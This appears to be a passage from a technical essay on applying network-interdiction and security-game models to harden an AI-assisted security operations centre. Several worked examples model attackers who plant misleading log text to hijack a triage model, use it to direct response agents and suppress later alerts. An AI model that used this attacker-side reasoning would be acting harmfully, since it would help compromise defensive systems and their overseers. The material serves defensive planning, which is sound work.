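Hardening the node with the most connections is a common shortcut, but it can miss the node that the defender should protect. In the company's network it would pick the triage model, which does belong to every smallest transversal in the original drawing. But in an example from Dziubiński and Goyal, the attacker removes a node with five links, and the defender should protect that one, even though another node has nine links and scores higher on the five other measures of importance they calculate. Removing a well-connected node may only make the network smaller, because its neighbours often have other ways to reach each other, while a node with fewer links can be the only connection between two groups.

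Sometimes a defender can do better by leaving a key node exposed and protecting a larger set instead. Dziubiński and Goyal call this a queen sacrifice. For example, suppose a hub is linked to six other nodes, which form two lines of three, with the middle node of each line linked to both ends. Let $f(x) = x^2$, with an attack cost of 6 and a protection cost of 6.5 per node.

| Protected | Attacker removes | Value left | Value left minus defence cost |
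|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The hub and both middle nodes | 4 | 4 |
| The hub | Four of the other six nodes | 9 | 2.5 |
| One middle node | The hub and the other middle node | 11 | 4.5 |
| Both middle nodes | The hub | 18 | 5 |
| All seven nodes | Nothing | 49 | 3.5 |

Protecting only the hub gives the worst result in the table, even though the hub is the only node that can split this network by itself. Protecting it keeps the network in one piece, in which each node is worth enough to attack, so the attacker removes four of them. If he takes the hub instead, two lines of three nodes remain. Removing an end node from a line destroys a value of only 5, which is less than the attack costs, so he stops. But removing an unprotected middle node would destroy 7, so the defender protects both middle nodes.

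Extra links do not always help either. In a 12-node network that Dziubiński and Goyal describe, the defender does best by protecting one node and accepting the loss of another. If one link is added, the attacker must remove two nodes to split the network, but the split does more damage. The defender then has to protect two nodes to prevent it. At a protection cost of 50, the defender's payoff falls from 51 to 44.

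All these results depend on valuing a network by the size of its pieces. *Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023) instead values each node by its number of links, because direct connections make work faster. A star with a protected centre is still the most secure design, but it usually gives the defender less value than a more densely linked one. Neither measure fits a SOC well. Counting nodes, for example, gives a human approver and a credential store the same value. The company would do better to estimate what it loses when each group of parts stops working together.

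### Putting the budget on the cheapest cut

Separators concern what the defence can still do after a loss. If the company is more worried that an attacker will reach a particular goal, such as the power to isolate its payment servers, it needs the attack graph.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, whose main subject is a defence that learns from past attacks, describe the best fixed defence for this case. Every step $e$ has an attack surface $w(e)$, which measures how hard the step is to defend. If the defender spends $d(e)$ on the step, the attacker must pay $d(e)/w(e)$ to take it. A cut is a set of steps such that every route from the start to the goal uses at least one of them. The minimum cut is the one with the smallest total attack surface, $Z$. The defender should spend the whole budget $B$ on the minimum cut, in proportion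 to attack surface:

$$d(e) = \frac{B\,w(e)}{Z}.$$

The attacker then pays $B/Z$ for any step in the cut. The invented figures below show how this would work for the company.

| Step | Attack surface |
|---|---|
| Plant log text that misleads the triage model | 6 |
| Break into the update channel | 3 |
| Corrupt the triage model through the update channel | 2 |
| Use the triage model to direct the endpoint-response agent | 2 |
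| Use the agent to isolate the payment servers | 4 |
| Break into the credential store | 1 |
| Use stolen tokens to isolate the payment servers | 5 |

The minimum cut consists of the step from the triage model to the agent and the break-in at the credential store, so $Z = 2 + 1 = 3$. With a budget of $300,000, the company spends $200,000 on controlling what the triage model can make the agent do and $100,000 on the store. Either route now costs the attacker $100,000. If the company had instead spread the money over the three ways in from outside (6 + 3 + 1 = 10), each would have cost the attacker $30,000.

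No other allocation can make the cheapest route cost more than $B/Z$. If we treat each step's attack surface as its capacity, the maximum flow from the start to the goal is $Z$, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. Because no step carries more than its capacity, the attacker's average cost over all routes, weighted by each route's share of this flow, is at most $B/Z$. The cheapest route cannot cost more than this average.

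Barth and colleagues call the result a perimeter defence, like a firewall around an office network. The company's perimeter runs through the middle of its defence, between the model that reads untrusted text and the agent that can act.

A perimeter is the best choice only if the attacker gains nothing until he reaches the goal. In another of their examples, a data centre has a web server of some value to the attacker and a more valuable database behind it. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker takes the web server for free. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the attacker goes through to the database and gets back five times what the attack cost him. Spending half on each limits his return to what he paid. The triage model resembles that web server, since an attacker who controls it can hide other activity even if he never reaches an agent. The company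 would therefore have to move some of its budget to the steps that lead to the triage model.

### Blocking routes through Active Directory

The most detailed work on choosing which steps to block concerns Active Directory, the Windows account system. It is directly relevant to AI agents with real permissions, because an identity-response agent that can disable Windows accounts needs a powerful account of its own, which is a node on the graph.

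The nodes in these graphs are computers, user accounts and security groups. An edge runs from A to B if someone who controls A can gain control of B. For example, an account may have administrator rights on a computer, and the computer's memory may hold another user's login details. The attacker usually starts from an ordinary account he has phished and works up to the most powerful one, Domain Admin. BloodHound, a program that both attackers and defenders use, finds the shortest route.

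The defender can block an edge by revoking access or adding monitoring. Some edges have to stay because people need them for work. The others take time to check, so if each takes an hour, an administrator can block eight in one working day.

Guo and colleagues (2021) show that the obvious greedy method, which repeatedly blocks the edge that helps most, fails when one route can substitute for another. In their small example, three entry accounts all lead to one node, which has two equally short routes to Domain Admin. Blocking only one of those routes achieves nothing, so a greedy defender with two blocks cuts off two of the entry accounts and leaves the third open. Blocking both routes would have stopped all three.

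Another test used an artificial network with 2,000 computers, 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, in which only 339 nodes had any route to Domain Admin. With five entry accounts and ten blocks, the attacker succeeded 48.3% of the time against the greedy choice of blocks and 30.8% against the best choice. But when four nodes were deleted to remove every loop in the graph, the greedy method found the best answer in all ten trials. A company whose permissions closely follow its organisation chart may not need anything more complicated than the greedy method.

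The attacker in those tests started from an entry account picked at random. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) instead models an attacker who chooses the entry account and route with the highest chance of success. Each step fails 5% or 20% of the time, depending on its type. The table gives his average chance of reaching Domain Admin over ten trials, each with 20 entry accounts.

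| Artificial network | Nodes | Edges | 5 blocks, greedy | 5 blocks, best | 10 blocks, greedy | 10 blocks, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 | 5,997 | 18,795 | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| R4000 | 12,001 | 45,780 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| ADS10 | 3,015 | 12,775 | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |

In the two lower rows, doubling the greedy defender's budget did not reduce the attacker's chance of success, presumably because he always had another equally good route. The best choice of ten blocks cut his chance on R4000 by more than two-thirds. If he can see only the probability that each edge is blocked, randomising the blocks lowers his chance further, to about 2% on that network.

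Finding the best set of edges is very hard on an arbitrary graph, but here it took a desktop computer a tenth of a second or less. Most nodes on an Active Directory graph have only one useful way onward, so the graph consists largely of stretches with no choices in them. The defender never needs more than one block per stretch and can place it on the last edge that can be blocked, so the program has to consider only the stretches.

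Real attackers also change course when a step fails. Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, give each edge three possible outcomes. The attacker may succeed and gain a foothold, fail and try something else, or be detected, which ends the attack. His chance of winning from state $s$, a record of what he has tried so far, is

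$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

where $a$ is the next stretch he tries and $s'$ is a state that may result. With 100 stretches there are up to $3^{100}$ states, so Goel and colleagues train a neural network to estimate $V$ and search for the blocks that make it small. On their smallest graph the result came within 0.1% of the optimum. An earlier version of the approach, in *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022), had come within 1% on a graph of the same size.

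These tests all used artificial graphs, because companies treat the real ones as sensitive, and the failure rates are assumptions. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, adds that most models assume a fixed graph, although edges appear and disappear as people log in and out. They may also recommend revoking a permission the business needs, so Ngo's own models submit proposed removals to an administrator and adjust the plan to the answers. Ngo still favours graph methods over the usual practice of ranking vulnerabilities by severity, because a ranked list does not show how several minor weaknesses combine into one route.

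### Imperfect hardening and parts that mislead

The assumption of perfect protection fits AI models poorly. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, even the strongest defence let some attacks through. Dziubiński and Goyal model imperfect protection in an appendix. If the attacker assigns resources $a$ to a node and the defender assigns $d$, the attacker takes the node with probability $a/(a+d)$.

They apply the formula to a network with two hubs, each linked to every outer node. The attacker has to remove both hubs to split the network, so perfectly protecting either hub would be enough. With imperfect protection, the defender should spend equally on the two. Suppose each side has two units to spend. If the defender puts both units on one hub, the attacker can take the other with a tiny fraction of a unit and spend the rest on the defended one, which gives him a chance of about 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2 of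 taking both. If the defender puts one unit on each, the attacker's best reply is to do the same, and his chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The company's two response agents are in a similar position, since the attacker has to remove both to cut off the credential store and the approver. If hardening were perfect, the company would need to harden only one of them, but because real hardening can fail, it should spend money on both. The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, and two agents running on the same model may not.

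Pal, Bluestein and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks*, simulated imperfect hardening on networks of 500 nodes. They assumed that a direct attack succeeds 10% of the time against a defended node and 90% of the time against an undefended one, and that the attacker can then spread to neighbouring nodes. Defending the most central nodes worked better than defending random ones. The shape of the network mattered more than which measure of centrality each side used, and trees resisted the spread about 50% better than stars and meshes. Pal and colleagues did not test a defence based on separators, so we can't tell whether a transversal would have done better than the most central nodes.

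An attacker who controls an AI part can also leave it in place to mislead its neighbours, whereas in Dziubiński and Goyal's model captured nodes are removed. In the four-node star, removing the hub destroys 13 units of value. If the attacker instead uses the hub to mislead the three outer nodes until they are worth nothing, he gains 16, and he is deterred only if the attack costs more than that.

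The difference is greater in a network where all four nodes are linked to each other. Removing one node leaves three that still work together, so the attacker gains only 16 − 9 = 7. If a captured node can mislead all its neighbours, he again gains 16. Extra links protect a network against the loss of a node by providing other routes, but they also let a captured node mislead more neighbours. Total deception is an extreme assumption, since in the persuasion model of Abedini and colleagues even an attacker at the centre of a star only partly persuaded the outer agents.

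Attack graphs handle capture better, since each node the attacker takes becomes a base for the next step. But Goel and colleagues' model fixes the chance of detection on each edge, whereas a captured triage model would lower it on every later edge. Suppose a route has five steps, each with a 10% chance of detection and no other way to fail. The attacker completes it with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the first step gives him control of the triage model and he suppresses all later alerts, his chance rises to 0.9. To model this, the company would need two detection rates for each later edge, one for when the triage model is sound and one for when the attacker controls it.

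## Choosing a set of parts to harden against the worst attack

The company can estimate what it loses when several parts fail together by modelling the work the parts do and how it would rearrange that work after an attack. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) did this for pipelines, borders and power grids. Its fullest model has three levels: a defender chooses which parts to protect, an attacker then disables parts to make the system as expensive as possible to run, and an operator then runs the system as cheaply as possible.

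### The operator's problem

Suppose the company has to sort 100 alerts an hour and has three ways to do it (the figures are invented). The triage model can sort up to 80 at $1 each. Older rule-based software, kept as a backup, can sort up to 40 at $3 each. Analysts can sort any number at $20 each.

Let $y_j$ be the number of alerts the operator sends to method $j$, $q_j$ the cost of each and $u_j$ the most that the method can handle. The operator solves

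$$\min_{y} \sum_j q_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j y_j = 100, \quad 0 \le y_j \le u_j.$$

The best plan sends 80 alerts to the triage model and 20 to the backup, and costs $140 an hour. If $Y$ is the set of plans that meet the limits, we can write the problem as $\min_{y \in Y} q \cdot y$.

This is a linear program, because the cost and the limits are sums of the variables, each multiplied by a constant. Many industries already use linear programs to run their systems. A power-grid operator may solve them thousands of times a day to check that the grid would survive the loss of any single component.

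### The attacker's problem

Let $a_j$ be 1 if the attacker disables method $j$ and 0 if he doesn't, and let $A$ be the set of attacks he has the resources for. If he can disable at most $T$ methods at once, $A$ contains every attack with $\sum_j a_j \le T$. Disabling a method removes its capacity, so the operator has to choose from a smaller set of plans, $Y(a)$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{y \in Y(a)} q \cdot y.$$

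We assume that the attacker can't disable the analysts, because if every part were within his reach, the operator might have no workable plan. With $T = 1$, disabling the backup raises the hourly cost to 80 × $1 + 20 × $20 = $480. Disabling the triage model raises it to 40 × $3 + 60 × $20 = $1,320, so he chooses the triage model.

Checking every attack soon becomes impractical. An attacker who can hit any 5 of 100 parts can choose from more than 75 million combinations, and each needs its own linear program. Brown and colleagues use duality to avoid checking them all.

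Every linear minimisation that has a solution also has a dual, a maximisation with the same best value. In this dual, $m$ is how much the minimum would rise if there were one more alert to sort, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are how much it would fall if the triage model or the backup, respectively, had room for one more alert. With no attack, the dual gives $m = 3$, $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 0$, and its value is 100 × 3 − 80 × 2 = 140, the same as before.

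Replacing the operator's minimisation with its dual leaves two maximisations, one inside the other, which merge into one. There is a snag. If an attack removes capacity, the merged problem contains the term $80(1-a_1)v_1$, which multiplies two unknowns and so isn't linear. Brown and colleagues therefore treat an attack as a rise in cost. Every alert sent to a disabled method costs an extra $p$, which is high enough that the operator never uses the method. The merged problem is then

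$$\max_{a,m,v}\; 100m - 80v_1 - 40v_2$$

subject to

$$m - v_1 \le 1 + p a_1, \quad m - v_2 \le 3 + p a_2, \quad m \le 20, \quad a_1 + a_2 \le T,$$

with $v_1, v_2 \ge 0$ and each $a_j$ equal to 0 or 1. This is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that everything in it is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it. Room for one more alert in the triage model never saves more than $20 − $1 = $19, so $p = 20$ is enough. (A needlessly large penalty makes the program harder to solve.) With $T = 1$ the solution is $a_1 = 1$, $m = 20$, $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 17$, which gives 2,000 − 680 = 1,320, as it should.

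This model, like Dziubiński and Goyal's, treats a compromised part as lost, so the operator sends its alerts elsewhere. If a hijacked triage model keeps running and nobody notices, the operator still sends it 80 alerts an hour. If it gets all 80 wrong and each wrong verdict costs $50, the company loses $4,000 an hour on top of its usual $140, about three times the cost of the outage. The company would need to model undetected compromise as a separate kind of attack, in which the operator's plan stays fixed.

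### The defender's problem

The defender moves before either of the others. As before, $x_i$ is 1 if the company hardens part $i$. Let $X$ be the set of plans it can afford and $A(x)$ the set of attacks that remain possible against plan $x$. Brown and colleagues assume that a hardened part is immune. The full problem is

$$\min_{x \in X}\; \max_{a \in A(x)}\; \min_{y \in Y(a)} q \cdot y.$$

The inner two levels give the residual loss $R(x)$, measured here as an hourly operating cost. If the company can harden only one sorting method, it should choose the triage model. That cuts the worst-case cost from $1,320 to $480, while hardening the backup would leave it unchanged.

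Duality can merge the inner two levels because the operator's problem is linear. Merging the outer level as well would require a dual for the attacker's problem, but the attacker's yes-or-no choices are whole-number variables, and a problem with such variables generally has no linear dual with the same value. The three levels therefore usually can't become one program of manageable size.

Instead, Brown and colleagues use decomposition, which alternates between two smaller problems. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, give a general version:

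1. Keep a list of the attacks found so far, and find the affordable plan that does best against that list. The true residual loss can't be lower than this plan's result, since the list may lack a worse attack.
2. Find the worst attack against that plan. The best residual loss can't be higher than the result, since the company could simply adopt the plan.
3. Add the new attack to the list and repeat until the two limits meet.

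The first step is manageable because the attacks on the list are fixed, so the program can choose the plan and the operator's response to each attack together, in a single minimisation. If the company runs out of time, the gap between the two limits is the most by which an undiscovered plan could improve on the best one found.

Small cases don't need any of this, because every combination of defence and attack can be checked. Alderson and colleagues describe choosing which three of the seven bridges around San Francisco Bay to protect against an attacker who can destroy two. There are 35 possible defences and 21 possible attacks, so 735 runs of a traffic model are enough to find the best defence. The company's seven parts allow only 128 hardening plans.

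Trying attacks at random is a poor substitute for finding the worst one. Using a model of the Soviet railways as they were in about 1955, Alderson and colleagues compared the worst attack of each size with 10,000 random ones. Even the most damaging random attack fell far short of the true worst. For the same reason, a company that tests its SOC by switching off parts at random is likely to underestimate the damage from the worst attack.

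### Pipelines, borders and power grids

Brown and colleagues applied each form of the model to a real or realistic system, using public data that an attacker could also have read.

The pipeline analysis used the two-level attacker model and compared a few defences by hand. It covered the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where two underground storage sites feed refineries, ports and export pipelines. With no defence, destroying both sites stops all output. A "critical backbone" of components connects the sites to the rest of the network. If this backbone is protected, an attacker has to destroy at least seven other components to cut output by more than half. Protecting everything within 10 miles of each site instead preserves three-quarters of capacity, however many attacks there are.

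The border case, around Yuma in Arizona, has a defender and an attacker but no operator. The infiltrator picks the route where he is least likely to be detected, and the defender places patrols and sensors to make even that route risky. The infiltrator's chance of getting through undetected is the product of his chances on each stretch of the route. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so his problem becomes finding the shortest path through a network. This is a linear program whose best solutions are whole numbers even if the program doesn't require them to be, so here duality does reduce the defender's whole problem to one program.

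With no improvements, the infiltrator's chance of being caught was 4%. A checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised it only to 7%, and a second checkpoint raised it to 11%. The infiltrator could see all of these. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on his preferred route raised his chance of being caught to 60%. Brown and colleagues trust the comparisons more than the percentages. They expect infiltrators to work out the deception eventually, and the defender may then need to randomise.

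They solved all three levels only for the power grid. In 2006 they couldn't yet do so for a full-sized grid, so they used a standard test system with 48 nodes and 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. The cost was $1,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand.

| Lines protected | Cost of the worst remaining attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
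| All four lines in the worst attack on the undefended grid, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The middle row follows a natural rule of thumb, which is to find the worst attack, defend everything it hits and spend whatever is left as well as possible. This leaves the grid almost 28% worse off than the best plan, which covers only two of the four lines. Under that plan, the attacker ignores the other two because they were valuable targets only in combination with the defended ones.

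### Why the best sets do not form a ranked list

Organisations often prefer to rank parts and harden them in order until the money runs out. The US Army, for example, ranks the assets it defends by how essential and exposed they are, how hard they would be to restore and how likely an enemy is to attack them.

Brown and colleagues object that such a list requires the best set of $n+1$ assets to contain the best set of $n$, although the two sets may have nothing in common. A town with one bomb-disposal truck will station it in the centre, but if it has two, it will station them at two other sites from which, together, they can reach the whole town faster. They say in an earlier tutorial, *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (2005), that anyone who has taken a course in discrete optimisation will recognise the flaw.

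The same thing can happen in the company's SOC. Suppose the company can harden only the triage model and the two response agents, at a cost of one unit each. An attacker has four routes, two to each agent. He can plant forged logs that mislead the triage model into misdirecting the agent, which causes a loss of 10, or he can exploit a flaw in the agent's own interface, which causes a loss of 6. Hardening any part on a route blocks that route, and the attacker takes the open route that causes the largest loss.

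| Hardened | Worst open route | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forged logs to either agent | 10 |
| Triage model | Flaw in either agent's interface | 6 |
| One agent | Forged logs to the other agent | 10 |
| Triage model and one agent | Flaw in the other agent's interface | 6 |
| Both agents | None | 0 |

With one unit, the company should harden the triage model. With two, it should harden both agents instead. No ranking gives both answers. If the company hardens the triage model first, the second unit brings no benefit, and the worst-case loss reaches zero only with the third. If it hardens an agent first, that unit has no effect unless a second one follows.

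The two agents are worth hardening only together. If the defender hardens just one, the attacker targets the other and causes the same loss, but hardening both removes the loss entirely. Scoring each part separately can't show this.

Decomposition finds the two-unit answer in three rounds. The list starts with one attack, forged logs that reach the endpoint-response agent. Hardening the triage model and that agent blocks it, but the attacker replies through the flaw in the identity-response agent, for a loss of 6. With that attack added to the list, the next plan hardens the triage model and the identity-response agent, which blocks both attacks. The attacker then replies through the flaw in the endpoint-response agent, again for a loss of 6. Only hardening both response agents blocks all three attacks on the list, and that plan leaves the attacker no other attack.

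If the money comes in stages, the company may have to accept a worse position now for a better one later. Suppose it receives one unit this year and another next year, and can't move hardening from one part to another. Starting with the triage model leaves a residual loss of 6 in both years. Starting with an agent leaves 10 in the first year and 0 in the second, which is a lower total over the two years, provided the second unit arrives.

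A larger team of attackers doesn't simply add targets to a smaller team's list either. Alderson and colleagues studied an unnamed real power system in which cutting a line takes one attacker and disabling a substation takes two to four. They found the worst attack for each team size from 1 to 12. Many components dropped off the target list as the team grew, and some came back later. Preparing for a small team is therefore not necessarily progress towards stopping a large one. Alderson and colleagues also asked the operator of another grid about losing several components at once. He first answered that it couldn't happen, because single failures were rare and quick to repair. His reasoning is fair for accidents, but attackers can deliberately disable several components at once.

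### When a ranked list or a greedy choice is good enough

A ranked list does work when parts do not depend on each other. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, a city has a limited number of teams to guard its subway stations, and an attacker sends a known number of teams to different stations. Guarded stations are immune, and the city's loss is the total value of the unguarded stations attacked. The attacker will hit the most valuable unguarded stations, so the city should guard its most valuable ones and send any extra team to the next most valuable. This ranking is exactly right because each attack hits one station, the losses add up, guards give complete protection and every station takes one team to guard.

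If the attacker can strike only once, working down the list in order of loss is sound even when some parts cost more to harden than others. Skipping the most valuable part gains nothing, because the attacker can still inflict that loss whatever else the defender hardens. The company's earlier choice among the update channel, the triage model and log collection was of this kind. With two strikes, following the list can be a mistake when costs differ. Suppose three parts have losses of 10, 9 and 8, and the first costs two units to harden while the others cost one each. A defender with two units who follows the list hardens the first part and can still lose 17. Hardening the other two instead limits the loss to 10.

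A greedy defender doesn't fix the ranking in advance but always buys whichever part helps most given what he already has. This method comes close to the best plan under three conditions:

- All parts cost the same to harden.
- Hardening a part never makes things worse.
- Returns diminish, meaning that hardening a part never helps more after other parts are hardened than it would have helped before. Mathematicians call this submodularity.

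To see why, let $F$ be the loss that the best set of $k$ parts would prevent and $G$ the loss that the greedy defender has prevented so far. Adding all $k$ parts of the best set to what he has would close the remaining gap, $F - G$. Because returns diminish, at least one of those parts must close $1/k$ of the gap if he buys it now. Each purchase therefore shrinks the gap by at least that fraction, and after $k$ purchases

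$$F - G \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k F.$$

With two purchases, the defender is sure to prevent at least 75% of what the best plan would, and with any number, at least about 63%.

The three-part example breaks the third condition, because hardening the second agent adds nothing by itself but adds 10 once the first agent is hardened. The greedy defender hardens the triage model first, finds that hardening either agent next would add nothing, and prevents 4 of a possible 10, or 40%.

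Suppose instead that the company faces many attackers, split equally among the four routes, and each attacker knows only one route. Every blocked route now helps, and the routes are worth 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 = 32 in all. Returns diminish because hardening a part adds nothing on routes that are already blocked. The greedy defender again starts with the triage model, which blocks routes worth 20, and then adds an agent, which blocks routes worth 6 more. The total of 26 is 81% of what hardening both agents would achieve. Greedy selection is therefore fairly safe against accidents and attackers who don't adapt, but the guarantee no longer holds when one attacker picks the best open route.

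It can still happen to give the right answer, as it did for Guo and colleagues on Active Directory graphs without loops. Brown and colleagues are more sceptical of shortcuts such as counting each node's links, which they argue lead to sensible plans only if the system is very simple or the attacker uses the same shortcut. If the system is small enough to solve exactly, the company can find the best set at each budget and check whether it contains the best set for the next smaller budget. If this holds at every budget, the company has a ranked list it can trust, at least until the system changes.

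### Attackers who switch routes after failing

In the models so far, attacks always succeed against unhardened parts and never against hardened ones. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) instead treats hardening as delay. Each attempt on a control $e$, such as a password check, takes the attacker a time $\ell_e$, which the defender chooses. These times must add up to 1 across all controls. The limit represents usability, because slow checks also delay legitimate users.

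After $k$ failures, the next attempt on control $e$ succeeds with probability $p_e(k)$, which never rises as failures mount. After a set number of failures the control locks him out. An attacker who reaches the target at time $t$ earns $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the prize loses value, and one who never gets there earns nothing. If $\pi$ is the attacker's policy, a rule for what to try next in every situation, the defender solves

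$$\min_{\ell}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda t}\right].$$

For a single control with a constant success probability $p$ and no lockout, the attacker's payoff is

$$\frac{\beta p}{1 - \beta(1-p)}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\lambda \ell}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, doubling the time per attempt from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts his payoff from 0.49 to 0.31.

When there are several controls, the attacker can switch between them. In one example, an attack on the first control succeeds 80% of the time on the first try but only 60% on the second, and an attack on another control succeeds 70% of the time. The attacker should try the first control once and, if that fails, move to the other.

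In Ling and colleagues' game, the controls form separate chains that meet only at the target. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the game to any attack graph built by joining smaller ones end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). The three-part example has this shape. On one route, the attacker misleads the triage model and then chooses between two agents. The two flaws that lead straight to an agent run in parallel with that whole route.

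Attack routes that share a first step can be much more dangerous than they appear when drawn separately. In an example from Tan and colleagues, one route is certain to succeed but takes 2.5 units of time. The other starts with a certain step that takes 1 unit and opens up 20 further controls. The attacker can try each control once, taking 0.1 units, with a 10% chance of success. The best policy takes the second route and earns 0.177. If we redraw the graph as 20 separate chains, each with its own copy of the first step, the slow route looks best, at 0.082. A defender using that graph would underestimate the danger by more than half. The triage model is a shared step of this kind, since an attacker who has misled it can try one agent after another.

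The attacker's best policy is always to try the available control with the highest index. A control's index measures how good his alternatives would have to be before he gave up on it. In the example, the shared first step has an index of about 0.177 and the slow route 0.082. In the redrawn graph, the first step of each separate chain has an index of only about 0.048. A control's index depends on its own state and on what lies beyond it, so a program can calculate it without listing every possible course of the attack. Tan and colleagues' program took under 15 seconds on every test graph, while a standard solver failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes.

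To find the best defence, their program starts with equal times and adjusts them in rounds. In each round, it works out the attacker's best policy, calculates how much each time affects his payoff, and shifts time towards the controls where it has the most effect. These small shifts lead to the best allocation because the times can take any value and the attacker's payoff is a convex function of them. The same method isn't guaranteed to find the best set of yes-or-no purchases, like those in the three-part example.

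A defender could save effort by assuming a simpler attacker, and Ling and colleagues measured how much this weakens the defence. Their greedy attacker always picks the control most likely to give way on the next attempt, after allowing for the time the attempt takes. The researchers planned one defence against this attacker and another against the best possible attacker, then tested both defences against the best attacker. Each chain had three controls, and each control locked after four failed attempts. The table gives the attacker's payoff in 4 of their 15 settings, averaged over five sets of randomly chosen controls.

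| Chains | $\lambda$ | Defence planned for the best attacker | Defence planned for the greedy attacker: payoff expected | Same defence: payoff against the best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.16 |

Across the 15 settings, when the defender planned for the greedy attacker, the best attacker earned roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as much as he otherwise would have. The defender also underestimated the attacker's earnings. With eight chains and $\lambda = 2$, the defender expected the attacker to earn 0.16, but the attacker earned 0.70.

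Some of the gap probably comes from the search for a plan rather than the assumption about the attacker. In the last row, the defence planned for the greedy attacker concedes 0.077 to that attacker. The other defence concedes only 0.060 to the best attacker, and therefore at most 0.060 to a greedy one, so the search missed a better plan. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this search is not guaranteed to find the best plan. But they also prove that even the best defence against a greedy attacker can be arbitrarily bad against a better attacker.

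The simpler assumption, that the attacker is short-sighted, does not distort the analysis if each chain has only one control. If controls get harder to breach with each failed attempt, the attacker can do no better than to try whichever is currently most likely to give way. If they get easier, his best strategy is to pick one and keep trying it. Short-sighted choices hurt the attacker, and assuming them misleads the defender, when there are more controls behind the first.

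In *The Illusion of Optimal Defense*, Shin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested fixed defences chosen by integer programming. At various budgets, an adaptive attacking agent consistently did better than attackers that moved at random, because it found efficient detours around the defended points.

The series-parallel game would need changes before the company could use it. In the game, each control appears only once in the graph and has its own time, but in the three-part example, hardening a response agent strengthens two routes at once. Tan and colleagues also show that finding the attacker's best policy becomes computationally hard in general when his goal requires several things in any order, such as a hijacked agent and an approver's stolen account.

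The assumption that failures never help the attacker fits passwords better than it fits language models. Someone who sends planted text to a triage model can reword it after each failure, and may learn which wording works. The attacker can keep trying unless the company counts suspicious log entries and blocks their source.

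## Spreading inspections across parts at random

Update signing and narrower agent permissions stay in place, so an attacker can study them for as long as he likes. Other protective work can move from part to part. An analyst can audit detection rules on Monday and the credential store's access list on Tuesday, and a red team (people paid to attack their own company's systems) can pick a new part each week.

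Inspections have an advantage over lasting hardening because the company can choose at random which part to inspect each day. An attacker may learn how often the company inspects each part, but he can't learn which part it will inspect today before it has chosen.

Suppose the update channel delivers three sets of detection rules, one each for payment servers, staff laptops and test machines. An attacker can alter one set a day to hide what he does on the machines it covers. Undetected tampering costs the company $100,000 if it affects the payment servers, $60,000 for the laptops and $20,000 for the test machines. The company has time to audit one set a day, and an audit always catches that day's tampering with the set before it does any harm.

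If the company always audits the payment rules, the attacker alters the laptop rules and the company loses 6. A fixed rotation is worse, because the attacker waits for a day when the payment rules aren't due and the company loses 10. Picking a rule set at random is better than always auditing the payment rules only if the company chooses the right odds. With equal chances, the payment rules go unaudited two days in three, so the company loses an average of 10 × 2/3 = 6.67 if the attacker alters them.

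### The security game

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast way to calculate the best probability of protecting each target. In its Stackelberg game, the defender commits to these probabilities instead of a fixed plan. The attacker learns them and then attacks one target.

There are $n$ targets and enough staff to inspect $m$ of them at a time. The coverage probability $p_i$ is the chance that target $i$ is inspected, or covered, and these probabilities can add up to at most $m$. Each target has four payoffs, one each for the attacker and the defender when it is covered and when it isn't. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20 if the attacked target is uncovered, while the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5 if it is covered. At a coverage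 probability of 0.75, the attacker's expected gain from attacking is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0.

If $U_i$ is the attacker's payoff when target $i$ is uncovered and $C_i$ is his payoff when it is covered, he expects

$$U_i - p_i\,(U_i - C_i)$$

from attacking it. He attacks a target for which this is highest. If several tie, the usual convention (a strong Stackelberg equilibrium) has him pick the one that suits the defender best.

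The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether an inspector covers it, which makes large games solvable. With 100 targets and 10 inspectors there are about 17 trillion possible assignments, but the defender needs only 100 probabilities, one for each target, to describe everything that affects the payoffs.

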